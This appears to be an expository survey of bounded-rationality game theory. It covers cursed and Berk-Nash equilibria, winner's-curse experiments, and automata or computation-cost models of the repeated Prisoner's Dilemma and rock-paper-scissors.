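In 2011 Steffen Huck, Jehiel and Tom Rutter tested the theory by having subjects play two games equally often. Some received statistics on past play that combined the two games, and others received separate statistics for each. The results largely fit the theory. Other subjects received raw data, and when it was hard to process, some behaved as if they had combined the games themselves. Jehiel nevertheless describes experimental validation of the theory as "still in its infancy".

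### Buying a company from someone who knows more

Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin introduced cursed equilibrium in 2005. In a cursed equilibrium, players know how often others take each action but neglect how those actions depend on what the others know. William Samuelson and Max Bazerman's company-purchase problem is a standard illustration. A company is worth v to its owner and 1.5v to a buyer, where v is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Only the owner knows v. The buyer makes a single bid b, and the owner accepts if b is at least v.

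The buyer should reason as follows:

1. The owner accepts with probability b/100.
2. If the owner accepts, v lies between 0 and b. It averages b/2, which makes the company worth 0.75b to the buyer.
3. The expected profit is therefore (b/100)(0.75b − b) = −b²/400.

Every positive bid loses money on average, so the correct bid is 0. A bid of 60, for example, buys companies worth 45 on average. No trade takes place, even though the company is always worth more to the buyer.

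A fully cursed buyer correctly works out that the seller accepts a bid of b with probability b/100, but overlooks that acceptance implies a lower company value. The buyer therefore values the company at 1.5 × 50 = 75 whatever the bid, and calculates the expected profit as (b/100)(75 − b), which is highest at b = 37.5. With that bid, the buyer expects to gain about 14 but loses about 3.5 on average.

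Eyster and Rabin also allow partial cursedness, measured by a number χ between 0 and 1. The buyer maximises χ times the cursed profit plus (1 − χ) times the correct profit. In this problem the buyer bids 150χ/(1 + 3χ), which is 30 when χ = 1/2.

The mistake can last if buyers see how often owners accept but never connect acceptance with value. Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, find this combination awkward because players with enough experience to know how others behave should also notice their own losses. Drew Fudenberg objected in 2006 that the curse typically weakens with experience, so it is not an equilibrium phenomenon.

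Cohen and Li keep the mistake but drop the assumption that players correctly predict how often others take each action. They repeatedly delete every action that a cursed player would not choose, given what the others might still do. In one of their examples, a project is good with probability ¾. Player 1 knows whether it is good and joins only if it is. Player 2 does not know. Player 2 gains 1 if both players join, but joining alone loses 1 if the project is good and 5 if it is bad.

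Player 1 stays away only from bad projects, so joining is worth ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 5 = −½ to player 2, who should stay out. A cursed player 2 correctly expects to be alone a quarter of the time, but assumes that the project is just as likely to be good when player 1 stays away. They therefore expect an average loss of ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 5 = 2 when alone, and joining seems to be worth ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 2 = ¼. A level-2 player would understand player 1's behaviour and stay out, whereas a cursed player joins no matter how many steps they reason.

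### The winner's curse in the laboratory

The winner's curse gets its name from auctions in which the prize is worth the same to everyone but nobody knows exactly how much, as with drilling rights. The highest bidder is usually the one who most overestimated the value. Bidders who fail to account for this overbid and lose money.

Christopher Avery and John Kagel tested a simple auction in 1997. Two bidders each saw a number drawn at random between 1 and 4, and the prize was worth the sum of the two. The higher bidder won and paid the other's bid. A cursed bidder who sees x bids x + 2.5, because the other number averages 2.5. In the symmetric equilibrium, a bidder who sees x bids 2x, because a small change in the bid matters only when the two bids are nearly equal. In that case the other bidder saw about the same number, making the prize worth about 2x.

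Inexperienced subjects bid 1.13x + 2.64 on average, which is statistically indistinguishable from the cursed rule. Experienced subjects bid 1.34x + 1.99, only slightly closer to equilibrium. In another experiment that Cohen and Li cite, managers from construction firms, who bid for contracts professionally, did no better than students.

*The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (Charness and Levin, 2009) removed the other player. Its 388 participants saw 100 cards on a screen, worth 0 to 99, before the computer turned them face down and shuffled them. Each participant entered a bid and then picked a card. If the bid was at least the card's value, the participant paid the bid and received 1.5 times the value. They played 60 rounds each, some with a different set of cards.

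Average bids in the six groups that used the standard cards ranged from 29 to 39, close to the cursed bid of 37.5. People made the correct bid of 0 in only 8 to 40 percent of rounds, depending on the group. To check whether people overbid only because bidding 0 was boring, the researchers also used cards worth 20 to 119, for which the best bid is 40 and the cursed bid is 62.5. The average bid was again near the cursed bid.

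These participants cannot have misjudged a seller, because there was none. Charness and Levin also used a simpler set in which half the cards were worth 0 and half were worth 99. Bidding 99 wins 49.5 or loses 99 with equal probability. Bidding 0 is best here even by the cursed formula, but many people bid 99. When the same choice was presented to 86 other people as a list of lotteries, about 80 percent chose correctly. Charness and Levin conclude that people have trouble reasoning about what a future event would reveal, whether or not it depends on anyone else.

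Cohen and Li discuss a 2025 experiment by L. Nagel, Niederle and Vespa in which subjects bid against computer players that copied the subjects' own past behaviour. The results were evidence against the idea that cursed bidders literally hold false beliefs about others. Beliefs may still play some part, since Koch and Penczynski conclude from their auction experiment that models have to relax both the assumption of consistent beliefs and the assumption that bidders correctly account for what winning reveals. In Cohen and Li's *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022), players learn from actions they have observed but neglect what hypothetical actions would reveal.

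Charles Holt and Roger Sherman provided an especially useful test in 1994 by changing the range of company values so that the same mistake would sometimes lead buyers to bid too little:

| Value to the owner | Best bid | Fully cursed bid | Bids observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 to 6.00 | 3.00 | 3.56 | above the cursed bid |
| 1.00 to 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | near both |
| 0.50 to 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | below the cursed bid |

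A cursed buyer overestimates the value of the companies that low bids attract, but also overlooks that a higher bid attracts better ones. When the range of values is narrow compared with the lowest value, the second error matters more and people bid too little, which eagerness to win cannot explain. Risk aversion is not enough to explain the winner's curse either. In *Risk Aversion and the Winner's Curse*, Holt and Sherman (2000) designed an auction in which attitudes to risk do not affect rational bids, and their subjects still suffered the curse.

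### The best fit among wrong models

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, developed a framework that includes many of these mistakes. Each player considers a set of models of how actions lead to results, and the true model may not be among them. (Priors that exclude the truth also cause trouble for agents who try to predict one another.) Players see the results of their own actions and adopt the model that fits best, meaning the one with the smallest average KL divergence from the truth:

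K(θ) = Σ P(s, x) Σ Q(y | s, x) ln[Q(y | s, x)/Qθ(y | s, x)]

Here P(s, x) is how often the player receives signal s and takes action x, Q is the true probability of result y, and Qθ is its probability under model θ. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each player chooses the best actions according to their best-fitting model. More data cannot correct the error, because the player never considers the true model. The player's behaviour affects P, and therefore which wrong model fits best.

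One of their examples is based on a story by Tversky and Kahneman. An instructor sees a student perform, praises or criticises the performance, then sees the student perform again. Both performances are pure luck, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The instructor wrongly believes that the second performance equals the first plus an effect of the feedback and some noise. The best-fitting effect for each kind of feedback is then the average change in performance after it.

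Suppose the instructor begins by praising above-average performances and criticising the rest. Above-average performances average 0.80, below-average ones average −0.80, and the next performance averages 0 in either case, so results fall by 0.80 on average after praise and rise by 0.80 after criticism. The instructor concludes that criticism works and starts to criticise good performances too, even though unfair feedback damages the instructor's reputation. If the damage is twice the size of the performance, the instructor eventually criticises everything below 0.88, or 81 percent of performances. Results then rise by 0.33 on average after criticism and fall by 1.43 after praise, so the evidence still seems to favour criticism.

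Esponda and Pouzo prove that if players keep updating their beliefs by Bayes' rule and their behaviour settles down, it settles at a Berk–Nash equilibrium, though it may never settle. When the models that players consider possible include the true one, this equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium if only one model fits the data, and a self-confirming equilibrium if several fit equally well. Fully cursed and analogy-based equilibria are also special cases of Berk–Nash equilibrium.

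### Trying each action once

A newcomer to a town might try each route to work once and then stick with the fastest. *Games with Procedurally Rational Players* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1998) studies populations of such players, who need to know only which actions are available. In a sampling equilibrium, the share of the population choosing an action equals the probability that a newcomer finds it best after trying each action once. Players who mistakenly settle on a worse action keep choosing it because they never try the others again.

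Take a game with these payoffs:

| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | 4 |
| **B** | 3 | 1 |

Let p be the share of people who play A. A newcomer prefers A if the opponent plays B during the trial of A, which has probability 1 − p. The newcomer also prefers A if the opponent plays A during that trial and B during the trial of B, which has probability p(1 − p). In equilibrium p = (1 − p) + p(1 − p), so p ≈ 0.62, compared with 0.75 in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

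Sampling can lead people to choose actions that are worse whatever others do. Suppose two people own two books each, value each of their own at 1 and each of the other's at 3, and decide independently how many to give away. Keeping both is always best, and everyone doing so is an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, people give away one book 28 percent of the time and both books 20 percent of the time. Someone who tries giving with a generous partner and keeping with a stingy one concludes that giving is better. Sethi (2000), in *Stability of Equilibria in Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, showed that equilibria of this kind, in which people play strictly dominated actions, can be dynamically stable.

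As the number of trials per action grows, sampling equilibria approach Nash equilibria, but this does not always benefit the players. In one of Osborne and Rubinstein's games, both actions pay 0 if the other player chooses A. If the other player chooses B, A pays 2 and B pays 1. With one trial of each action, about 59 percent of players choose A and the average payoff is 0.66. With many trials, nearly everyone learns that A is better, and the average payoff falls towards 0.

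### Who chooses the mistake?

A theorist who can give players any wrong model may be able to explain almost any behaviour after the fact. Holt and Sherman's experiment largely avoids this problem because it keeps the mistake fixed and changes the game. Jehiel argues that the setting should determine the analogy classes. For example, if bidders see past bids without names, they can learn only the average for all bidders. This approach works well when researchers know what feedback people received, as they did in the 2011 experiment, but less well when they must infer the classes from behaviour. *Coarse Agents and Intergroup Phenomena* (2026) takes the classes from the groups that people belong to.

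In *Endogenous Clustering and Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium*, Jehiel and Weber (2025) derive the classes from the players' attempts to predict others. Each player can use only a few classes and sorts games into them to minimise prediction errors. Suppose opponents choose A in 0, 10, 80 and 90 percent of cases in four equally common games. A player with two classes puts the first two games in one and the last two in the other, and expects opponents to choose A 5 percent of the time in the first class and 85 percent in the second. But these expectations affect how the player acts, which may change the opponents' behaviour and therefore the best classes.

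Sometimes no single way of sorting the games is stable, and people who see the same data have to sort them differently. Jehiel and Weber prove that an equilibrium always exists if the theory allows people to differ in this way and there are finitely many games and actions. By contrast, when players care enough about matching each other's choices, nearly any set of categories can be stable, so the theory rules out little. The modeller also has to choose the number of categories.

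*Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (2020) is about which wrong models would survive if the more successful ones spread. Coarse analogy classes can survive because they help players sustain cooperation. In some cases, players who use them coexist with fully rational players, and both groups do equally well.

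## Players with limited memory in repeated games

Limited memory can help players cooperate, as coarse analogy classes sometimes do, but it can also make cooperation collapse. The effect depends largely on whether memory has a fixed limit or using more of it lowers a player's payoff.

### Strategies as machines

A strategy for a repeated game prescribes an action after every possible history of the opponent's moves. Three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma have seven such histories (one before the first round, two before the second and four before the third), so there are 2⁷ = 128 strategies. Neyman points out in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that writing down the number of strategies for a hundred rounds would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books.

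People presumably use simpler rules. In 1981 Robert Aumann proposed modelling these as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states. Each state prescribes an action, one state is the starting point, and a transition rule gives the next state for each action the opponent might take. The current state is the machine's only record of the past.

Two famous strategies need only two states, Cooperate and Defect, and start in Cooperate:

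- Tit-for-tat moves to Cooperate whenever the opponent has just cooperated and to Defect whenever the opponent has just defected. It therefore copies the opponent's last move.
- Grim trigger stays in Cooperate until the opponent defects. It then moves to Defect and never leaves.

A strategy that punishes each defection for three rounds and then forgives needs four states, because it must track how many rounds of punishment are left.

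### The folk theorem

Suppose the Prisoner's Dilemma is repeated forever and players care about their long-run average payoff. With the payoffs used so far (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), a player can guarantee an average of at least 1 by always defecting. Under the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published it, any pair of average payoffs that some mixture of the four outcomes can produce is the result of some Nash equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least 1.

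Mutual cooperation qualifies, but so do mutual defection and some very unequal arrangements. For example, Rowena and Colin might both cooperate in odd rounds, while in even rounds Rowena defects and Colin cooperates. Rowena then averages 4 and Colin 1.5. If either breaks the pattern, the other defects forever. The player who broke it gains once, which doesn't change the long-run average, and then gets at most 1 per round, so even Colin does better by keeping to the pattern.

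Rubinstein (1986) points out in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that requiring players to use finite automata hardly changes this theorem. A machine needs one state for each round of the pattern and one more for the punishment, so Rowena and Colin need three states each. The theorem changes only when the number of states is limited or when extra states lower a player's payoff.

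### A limit on the number of states

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, backward induction leads both players to defect throughout. But suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and each player's strategy must be carried out by a finite automaton with at most 99 states. Both players use grim trigger, which cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects in every later round. The only profitable deviation is to defect in round 100, when the opponent can no longer retaliate. An automaton needs 100 states to cooperate for 99 rounds and then defect, so neither player can deviate this way, and cooperation throughout is an equilibrium.

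While both players cooperate, a machine receives the same input in every round, so to defect for the first time in round 100 it needs 100 states: 99 different cooperating states and a defecting one. A machine with only 99 states has to defect by round 99 or not at all. Defecting in round 99 earns 5 + 1 in the last two rounds, no more than the 3 + 3 from cooperating, and defecting earlier is worse. Grim trigger is therefore a best response to itself. As Aaronson (2011) explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, backward induction fails here because it relies on strategies that neither player can carry out.

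Neyman proved a much stronger result in 1985. For any whole number k and a sufficiently long game of n rounds, if both players' limits lie between n^(1/k) and n^k states, there is an equilibrium in which each player's average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff from mutual cooperation. Since n^k can be far larger than n, the result includes machines with enough states to count to the last round.

These players can cooperate because the equilibrium strategies use up their memory. The machines begin by playing a prescribed string of actions, which Rubinstein calls "a password to heaven", and storing it leaves too few states to count the remaining rounds. A single string of fewer than n actions cannot fill a machine with more than n states, so the players randomize, and each machine needs enough states to handle many possible strings.

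In *Computer Science and Game Theory*, Halpern (2008) reports sharper bounds by Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis for the n-round prisoner's dilemma. If both players can use at least 2^(n−1) states, they defect in every round of every equilibrium. But if at least one of them has fewer than about 2^(n/132) states, a sufficiently long game has an equilibrium in which both average more than 2.9 per round, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3.

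Limiting players' memory makes cooperation possible but not certain. Neyman shows that, for a wide range of memory limits, the equilibrium payoffs of long finite games approach the full set of payoffs in the folk theorem, which still includes the payoff from mutual defection.

*Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) objects that the strategies in these equilibria are complex and need large automata, so they do not explain why people cooperate. Mor and Rosenschein, in *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, add that a pattern designed to use up all of a machine's memory will collapse if the players sometimes make mistakes. Both objections apply to the password strategies but not to the simpler case in which the players can't count to the end. However, an inability to count can't explain why people also cooperate in laboratory games of about ten rounds, since almost anyone can count to ten.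 Doubt about whether the opponent is rational can explain cooperation in short games without any limit on memory.

Mor and Rosenschein limit players' computing time instead of their memory. In their model the game lasts for a fixed number of clock ticks, and a player who is still computing when the clock ticks misses that round. Checking whether the opponent has just cooperated fits into one tick, but checking whether the last round has arrived takes longer. A player who makes the longer check misses a round, and an opponent using grim trigger treats the missed round as a defection. Two grim-trigger players can therefore cooperate to the end with no password. Under grim trigger, though, a single accidental defection or delay still ends cooperation for good.

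### A price for each state

If players can use machines with as many states as they like but prefer fewer, grim trigger is not an equilibrium even in an endless game. Rubinstein assumes that players care first about their average payoff and use the number of states only to break ties. This represents a very small reduction in payoff for every state in every round, whether or not the machine uses that state.

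Suppose both players start with grim trigger:

1. They cooperate in every round, so neither machine ever enters its Defect state.
2. One player deletes that state. The remaining machine always cooperates, earns the same payoff as before and is cheaper.
3. The other player can now switch to always defecting and earn 5 per round instead of 3.

Tit-for-tat fails for the same reason. A threat can survive only if the states that carry it out are also used in ordinary play. Rubinstein compares the loss of unused states to the decay of institutions and human abilities that nobody uses.

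One solution is for the players to punish each other at the start of the game. Rubinstein describes a machine with two states, Showoff and Cooperative. It starts in Showoff, where it defects, and moves to Cooperative only if the opponent defects too. It then cooperates until the opponent defects, which sends it back to Showoff. Two such machines defect once and cooperate forever after. Neither player can delete Showoff before the game, because the opponent's machine starts cooperating only after that player has defected.

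In 1988 Dilip Abreu and Rubinstein found that in equilibria of this kind, both machines must have the same number of states, and each state of one machine occurs together with a particular state of the other. In the repeating part of the game, whenever one player changes action, so does the other. If only Colin changed action between two rounds, Rowena could use a single state for both rounds and have her machine move on when Colin's action changed.

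This rules out many payoffs that the folk theorem allows. The long-run pattern can mix mutual cooperation with mutual defection, or rounds in which only Rowena defects with rounds in which only Colin does, but it cannot combine outcomes from both groups. The arrangement that gives Rowena 4 and Colin 1.5 is no longer an equilibrium, because Rowena alternates between cooperating and defecting while Colin always cooperates, which mixes mutual cooperation with rounds in which only Rowena defects.

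### How high a price cooperation can survive

Rubinstein's tie-breaking rule does not cover cases where using memory substantially lowers a player's payoff. *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (Muhammad and Joseph, 2026) subtracts a cost c for each state from a player's average payoff and calculates how large c can be before mutual cooperation becomes impossible in equilibrium.

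Their solution, a "password" machine, generalises the Showoff machine. It has N defecting states in a row, followed by one cooperating state. It moves forward each time the opponent defects, reaches the cooperating state after N mutual defections, and stays there as long as the opponent cooperates. Any other move by the opponent sends it back to the start.

With N = 2 the machine has three states. When two copies play each other, they defect twice and then cooperate forever. The first two rounds don't affect the long-run average, so each player gets 3 − 3c.

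The obvious way to save money is to use the one-state machine that always defects. It gets through the password without storing it, takes advantage of the opponent's single act of cooperation, and sends the opponent back to the start. Its payoffs repeat in the cycle 1, 1, 5, which averages 7/3, so the player gets 7/3 − c. The password machine is at least as good if

3 − 3c ≥ 7/3 − c, or c ≤ 1/3.

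No other small machine does better. To reach lasting cooperation, a machine must defect twice and then cooperate, even though the opponent has only defected so far. This requires counting, which takes three states. Larger machines do not help either, because no strategy averages more than 3 against this opponent.

For a general N, always defecting earns P in N rounds out of every N + 1 and T in the remaining one. The same comparison then gives

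c ≤ [N(R − P) − (T − R)] / [N(N + 1)]

| Length of password (N) | Average payoff from always defecting | Highest cost per state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1.80 | 0.30 |

A longer password makes always defecting less attractive but takes more states to store. With these payoffs, the best compromise is N = 2 or N = 3, and the threshold is 1/3, one sixth of the 2 points per round that mutual cooperation adds to each player's payoff. One defection is not enough, because a player who always defects would alternate between 1 and 5, averaging the same 3 points as from cooperation while using fewer states. If T were 4 instead of 5, one defection would be enough and the threshold would rise to 1/2.

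Muhammad and Joseph also prove that no other pair of machines can sustain mutual cooperation at a higher cost. In any such equilibrium, players have deleted every unused state and reduced the cooperative phase to a single state, so all the defecting states must belong to the opening. Against an opponent who always defects, such a machine cannot defect forever, so it must cooperate at least once in every n rounds, where n is its number of states. Always defecting therefore earns at least as much against it as against a password machine of the same size.

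### Replacing the machine during play

The password works only if players cannot change their machines during the game. The defecting states have no use after the opening, so a player who can replace the machine in round N + 1 will switch to one that always cooperates, which earns the same 3 per round and saves N × c. The opponent can then switch to always defecting.

Rubinstein studied semi-perfect equilibrium, in which no player wants to change machines at any point during play. He showed that mutual cooperation cannot last in such an equilibrium when a machine's states have a very small cost, and Muhammad and Joseph proved the same for every positive cost.

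Taking turns can survive between players whose machines have two states, a giving state in which the machine cooperates and a taking state in which it defects. After giving, a machine always moves to taking. It moves back to giving only if the opponent has just cooperated. If one player starts by giving and the other by taking, they alternate between payoffs of 0 and 5 and average 2.5 each. A player who refuses to give faces an opponent who keeps taking. Both machines use both states every two rounds, so neither player can delete the taking state that punishes such a refusal.

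Each player gets 2.5 − 2c from this arrangement. A player who switched to always cooperating would average 1.5 − c, and one who switched to always defecting would get 1 − c. Taking turns is therefore stable up to c = 1, three times the threshold for mutual cooperation:

| Cost per state | What equilibrium allows with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 |
|---|---|
| 0 | all the payoffs in the folk theorem that finite machines can produce |
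| above 0, up to 1/3 | mutual cooperation, if players cannot change machines later |
| above 0, up to 1 | taking turns, even if they can |
| above 1, up to 2 | not fully known |
| above 2 | mutual defection only |

Mutual defection is an equilibrium at every cost. Muhammad and Joseph conjecture that it is the only equilibrium in this game when the cost is above 1. They checked all pairs of machines with up to two states, and some with three, using five sets of payoffs, and found no counterexample.

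Any positive cost c per state eliminates some of the folk theorem's payoffs. A player can always switch to a one-state machine that always defects, so no machine in equilibrium can have more than 1 + (T − P)/c states. At c = 0.1, the limit is 41 states. Finitely many machines fall within any such limit, so they can produce only finitely many of the theorem's infinitely many average payoffs.

### Foresight, randomization and evolution

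Grim trigger fails because a player deletes the punishment state without considering how the opponent will respond. Chen (2010), in *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium*, gives players more foresight. In a "lean equilibrium", players simplify a strategy only if the result is still a Nash equilibrium in terms of payoffs. Deleting the punishment state would give the opponent a reason to defect, so the player keeps it, and two grim-trigger players can cooperate. This assumption seems reasonable when the opponent could notice the change and respond, but less so when players choose their machines without seeing each other's, because a player could then delete the state unnoticed.

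Randomization can protect threats too. In *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, Hernández and Solan (2018) let players choose their machines at random. Each state in a machine reduces its player's payoff by a fixed amount. As that amount falls towards zero, the folk theorem holds again for every payoff pair that gives both players more than they can guarantee themselves. The players begin with a punishment phase, go through a long fixed sequence of moves, and then settle into the intended pattern. To play that pattern, each machine reuses some states from the long sequence. An opponent doesn't know which states these are, so it is hard to design a smaller machine that exploits them.

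This result is consistent with Muhammad and Joseph's finding that every positive cost eliminates some payoffs. Muhammad and Joseph hold the cost fixed and exclude randomization, while Hernández and Solan allow randomization and let the machines grow as the cost falls. Choosing at random is itself complicated, so Hernández and Solan suggest that the player may be an employer with plenty of computing power and the machine an employee who has learned a simple routine. Alternatively, each player may use a definite machine without knowing which kind of opponent they will meet.

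In evolutionary models, strategies that earn more become more common, and nobody has to work out an equilibrium. Binmore and Samuelson's *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata* uses a modified test of whether a population can resist newcomers, in which the number of states again matters only when payoffs are equal. Only outcomes with the highest total payoff pass. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, that outcome is mutual cooperation, which Rubinstein's semi-perfect equilibrium excludes.

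But the conclusion depends on the tie-breaking rule. Cooper (1996), in *Supergames played by finite automata with finite costs of complexity*, replaced only that rule with a definite cost per state and obtained a folk theorem, in which stable populations can come close to any payoff between mutual defection and mutual cooperation if the cost is low enough. Van Veelen and García (2019), in *In and out of equilibrium II*, extended this result to players who value future rounds less than present ones. They found that a population of defectors can resist any sufficiently small group of newcomers. The more cooperative equilibria are all vulnerable to indirect invasion, in which a harmless newcomer spreads by chance and makes room for a damaging one. Even so, the average level of cooperation over time can vary widely.

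Cooperation also depends on which kind of complexity is penalized. In *Finite automata play repeated prisoner's dilemma with information processing costs*, Ho simulated evolution in a finitely repeated game, starting from a population that mostly defected. Cooperation emerged when states carried no penalty, broke down when larger machines were penalized, and survived when machines were penalized for switching between states instead. This fits the rest of the theory, since cooperating machines rarely switch states. A penalty on switching therefore hardly affects an unused punishment state, whereas a penalty on size gives players a reason to delete it.

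### Which strategies people use

Experimenters cannot run an endless game, so after each round they usually continue the game with a fixed probability. To estimate which strategies people use, they list candidate strategies and assume that each person follows one of them with occasional mistakes. They find the share of people using each strategy that makes the observed choices most likely.

Suppose an opponent cooperates, defects and then cooperates twice. The subject's choices are C, C, D, C, and people make a mistake in 10 percent of rounds:

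| Strategy | Prescribed choices | Probability of the observed choices |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C, C, D, C | 0.66 |
| Grim trigger | C, C, D, D | 0.07 |
| Always defect | D, D, D, D | 0.001 |

Tit-for-tat fits the observed choices best. But if the opponent had cooperated in all four rounds, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always cooperating would all have led to the same choices. When cooperation never breaks down, players don't use their punishment states, so they could delete those states without loss, and researchers cannot observe them.

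In 2019 Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette avoided this problem by having subjects specify their strategies in advance. Most chose always defect, tit-for-tat or grim trigger. The statistical method recovered these choices fairly well from round-by-round behaviour, but only under certain conditions.

None of these strategies needs more than two states, so people seem to prefer simple rules. Yet tit-for-tat and grim trigger both keep the punishment state that players in Rubinstein's model would delete, possibly because people face a mixture of opponents. If a tenth of opponents always defect and the rest use grim trigger, a player who always cooperates averages 0 against the defectors, while a player who uses grim trigger averages 1. The punishment state therefore raises the player's overall average by 0.1, so it is worth keeping if having the extra state lowers the player's payoff by less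 than that.

Mistakes can also make additional states worthwhile. In 2012 Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber ran experiments in which the computer sometimes changed a player's intended action. When the payoffs made cooperation possible in equilibrium, the successful strategies did not retaliate after a single defection, and many returned to cooperation after punishing. A strategy that retaliates only after a second defection needs at least three states, because it must keep track of the first defection while still cooperating.

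## Players who pay for computation

In Rubinstein's model, every state of a machine lowers its player's payoff, whether or not the player uses that state. Other reductions in payoff arise only when a program runs, and depend on the problem it has to solve. Halpern and Pass (2014) developed a theory of these reductions in *Algorithmic Rationality*, having first drafted it in 2007. In their machine games, each player chooses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. The machine takes the player's private information as input and produces an action. A complexity function assigns a number to each run of a machine on an input. This number can represent time, memory, the length of the program or the effort of giving up a familiar strategy. Payoffs depend on everyone's actions and on the complexity of everyone's runs, so a player can care about finishing before the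 others.

### Declining to compute

Their simplest example has one player, who sees a random odd number with n binary digits and is asked whether it is prime. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. If computation is free, the player should always work out the answer, however large n is. If working it out costs k dollars, the player nets 2 − k dollars by doing so and should decline if k exceeds 1.

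Guessing is not a good substitute. About 3 percent of odd numbers with 100 binary digits are prime, so a player who always answers "composite" loses about $27 on average. (Above roughly 2,900 digits, primes are so rare that this guess does beat declining.)

For any particular number, a machine that prints the right word without computing anything would earn $2. The player can't take advantage of this, because they would first have to work out which word to print. In machine games, unlike ordinary games, a strategy that is best on average may not be best for each piece of private information that the player might receive.

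Computation costs also change the value of information. Suppose a safe contains a secret worth $1 million and opens with a combination of 40 binary digits. Knowing the first 20 digits reduces the number of combinations left to try from about a trillion to about a million, so anyone who has to try them one by one would pay to learn those digits. The standard calculation assigns the digits no value, because they give no information about the secret itself.

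A theorist who can freely choose the costs can make any computable strategy an equilibrium by assigning high costs to all the others. Halpern and Pass accept this but reply that people do keep to strategies they know are not the best, because switching takes effort. Such an explanation still needs separate evidence about the costs. The model also assumes that players know the cost of every machine and can find the best one at no cost, a gap it shares with bounded optimality.

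### A game without an equilibrium

Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in every finite game, but it relies on mixed strategies, and choosing at random may take effort. Halpern and Pass (2018), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, give a short version of their example. In rock-paper-scissors, the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and a draw gives both players 0. A player who randomizes also pays a small charge ε, while playing a fixed action is free. This game has no equilibrium, for the following reasons:

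1. The expected payoff of a mixed strategy is an average of the payoffs of the actions in it, so at least one of those actions does as well as the mixture.
2. Playing that action every time saves ε, so a player who randomizes can always do better by stopping. In an equilibrium, both players would therefore have to use fixed actions.
3. Whatever two fixed actions they use, at least one player is not winning and could win by switching.

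If both players still randomize evenly, neither can gain more than ε by changing strategy, so the usual solution remains nearly an equilibrium when the charge is small.

Rock-paper-scissors can lack an equilibrium even without a direct charge for randomizing. Suppose the first 10,000 steps of computation are free, further steps reduce the player's payoff, and the only source of chance is a fair coin. A player can toss it twice and play rock after two heads, paper after heads then tails, and scissors after tails then heads, starting again after two tails. This gives each action a probability of exactly one third, but there is no limit on how many tosses it may take. If the player must stop after T tosses, there are 2^T equally likely sequences, which cannot be split into three equal groups. The player therefore cannot produce the even mixture within the free steps, and the game has no equilibrium.

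Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium does exist if randomizing carries no penalty. Their proof covers games in which players choose from a finite set of deterministic machines, there are finitely many possible inputs, and a computer can calculate the payoffs and probabilities. Each machine then counts as an action whose payoff includes the penalty for running it, and Nash's theorem applies. They also have to show that a machine can carry out the random choice, because equilibrium probabilities can be irrational numbers. Penalty-free randomizing is easy to accept under Aumann and Brandenburger's reading of mixed strategies, in which nobody has to randomize.

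People who need to be unpredictable are often bad at it. Mark Walker and John Wooders found that professional tennis players switch the direction of their serve too often to be random. In Halpern and Pass's account, this can still be an equilibrium if detecting the pattern takes the receiver more effort than it is worth.

### When a full report is too expensive

Economists who design auctions or voting rules rely on the revelation principle. Suppose players send messages to a mediator, who then advises them what to do, and their strategies form an equilibrium. By the revelation principle, there is another mediator with whom truthfully reporting all private information and following the advice is an equilibrium. A designer can therefore consider only schemes in which players truthfully report everything they know.

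The principle fails if reporting reduces players' payoffs. In Halpern and Pass's example, two players each have a number with n binary digits. The numbers are either identical or agree in at most k places, where k is much smaller than n. Each player earns 1 for correctly saying whether the numbers are identical, provided they have sent at most k + 1 digits, and nothing otherwise.

When n = 100 and k = 3, different numbers agree in at most three places, so four matching digits prove that the numbers are identical. If both players send their first four digits, the mediator can compare them, and both players learn the answer and earn 1, the most they can get. Reporting all 100 digits earns nothing, whatever the mediator does with them, so full reporting is never an equilibrium. A designer who considered only full reports would miss this scheme. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm made a similar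 point in 2004 without this formal model.

### Cooperation when counting is costly

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round, players limited to small automata can cooperate because they cannot count the rounds. Halpern and Pass's players can count them, but choosing a machine that uses memory lowers a player's total payoff by at least α. In each round of their version, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each −3. A player who defects alone gets 5, and the other gets −5. Players value later rounds less, so a payoff in round m is multiplied by δ^m, where δ is between ½ and 1.

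Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat in a game of N rounds:

1. The best reply, ignoring costs, is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. This earns 5 instead of 3 in round N, an extra 2δ^N.
2. To recognise the last round, a machine has to keep count, which costs at least α.
3. A machine without memory sees only the opponent's last move, and that is the same in every round while both cooperate. It cannot defect in the last round without being at least as likely to defect earlier. An early defection gains 2 at once but loses at least 6 in the next round, when the opponent retaliates.

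If α is at least 2δ^N and the game has more than two rounds, tit-for-tat is a best response to itself, and both players cooperate to the end. With δ = 0.9, defecting in the last round is worth 0.70 in a game of ten rounds and 0.01 in a game of fifty. Any positive cost of memory is enough if the game is long enough. In the ten-round game, though, the cost would have to be at least about 4 percent of a player's total earnings from cooperating, which seems high for the memory needed to keep track of ten rounds.

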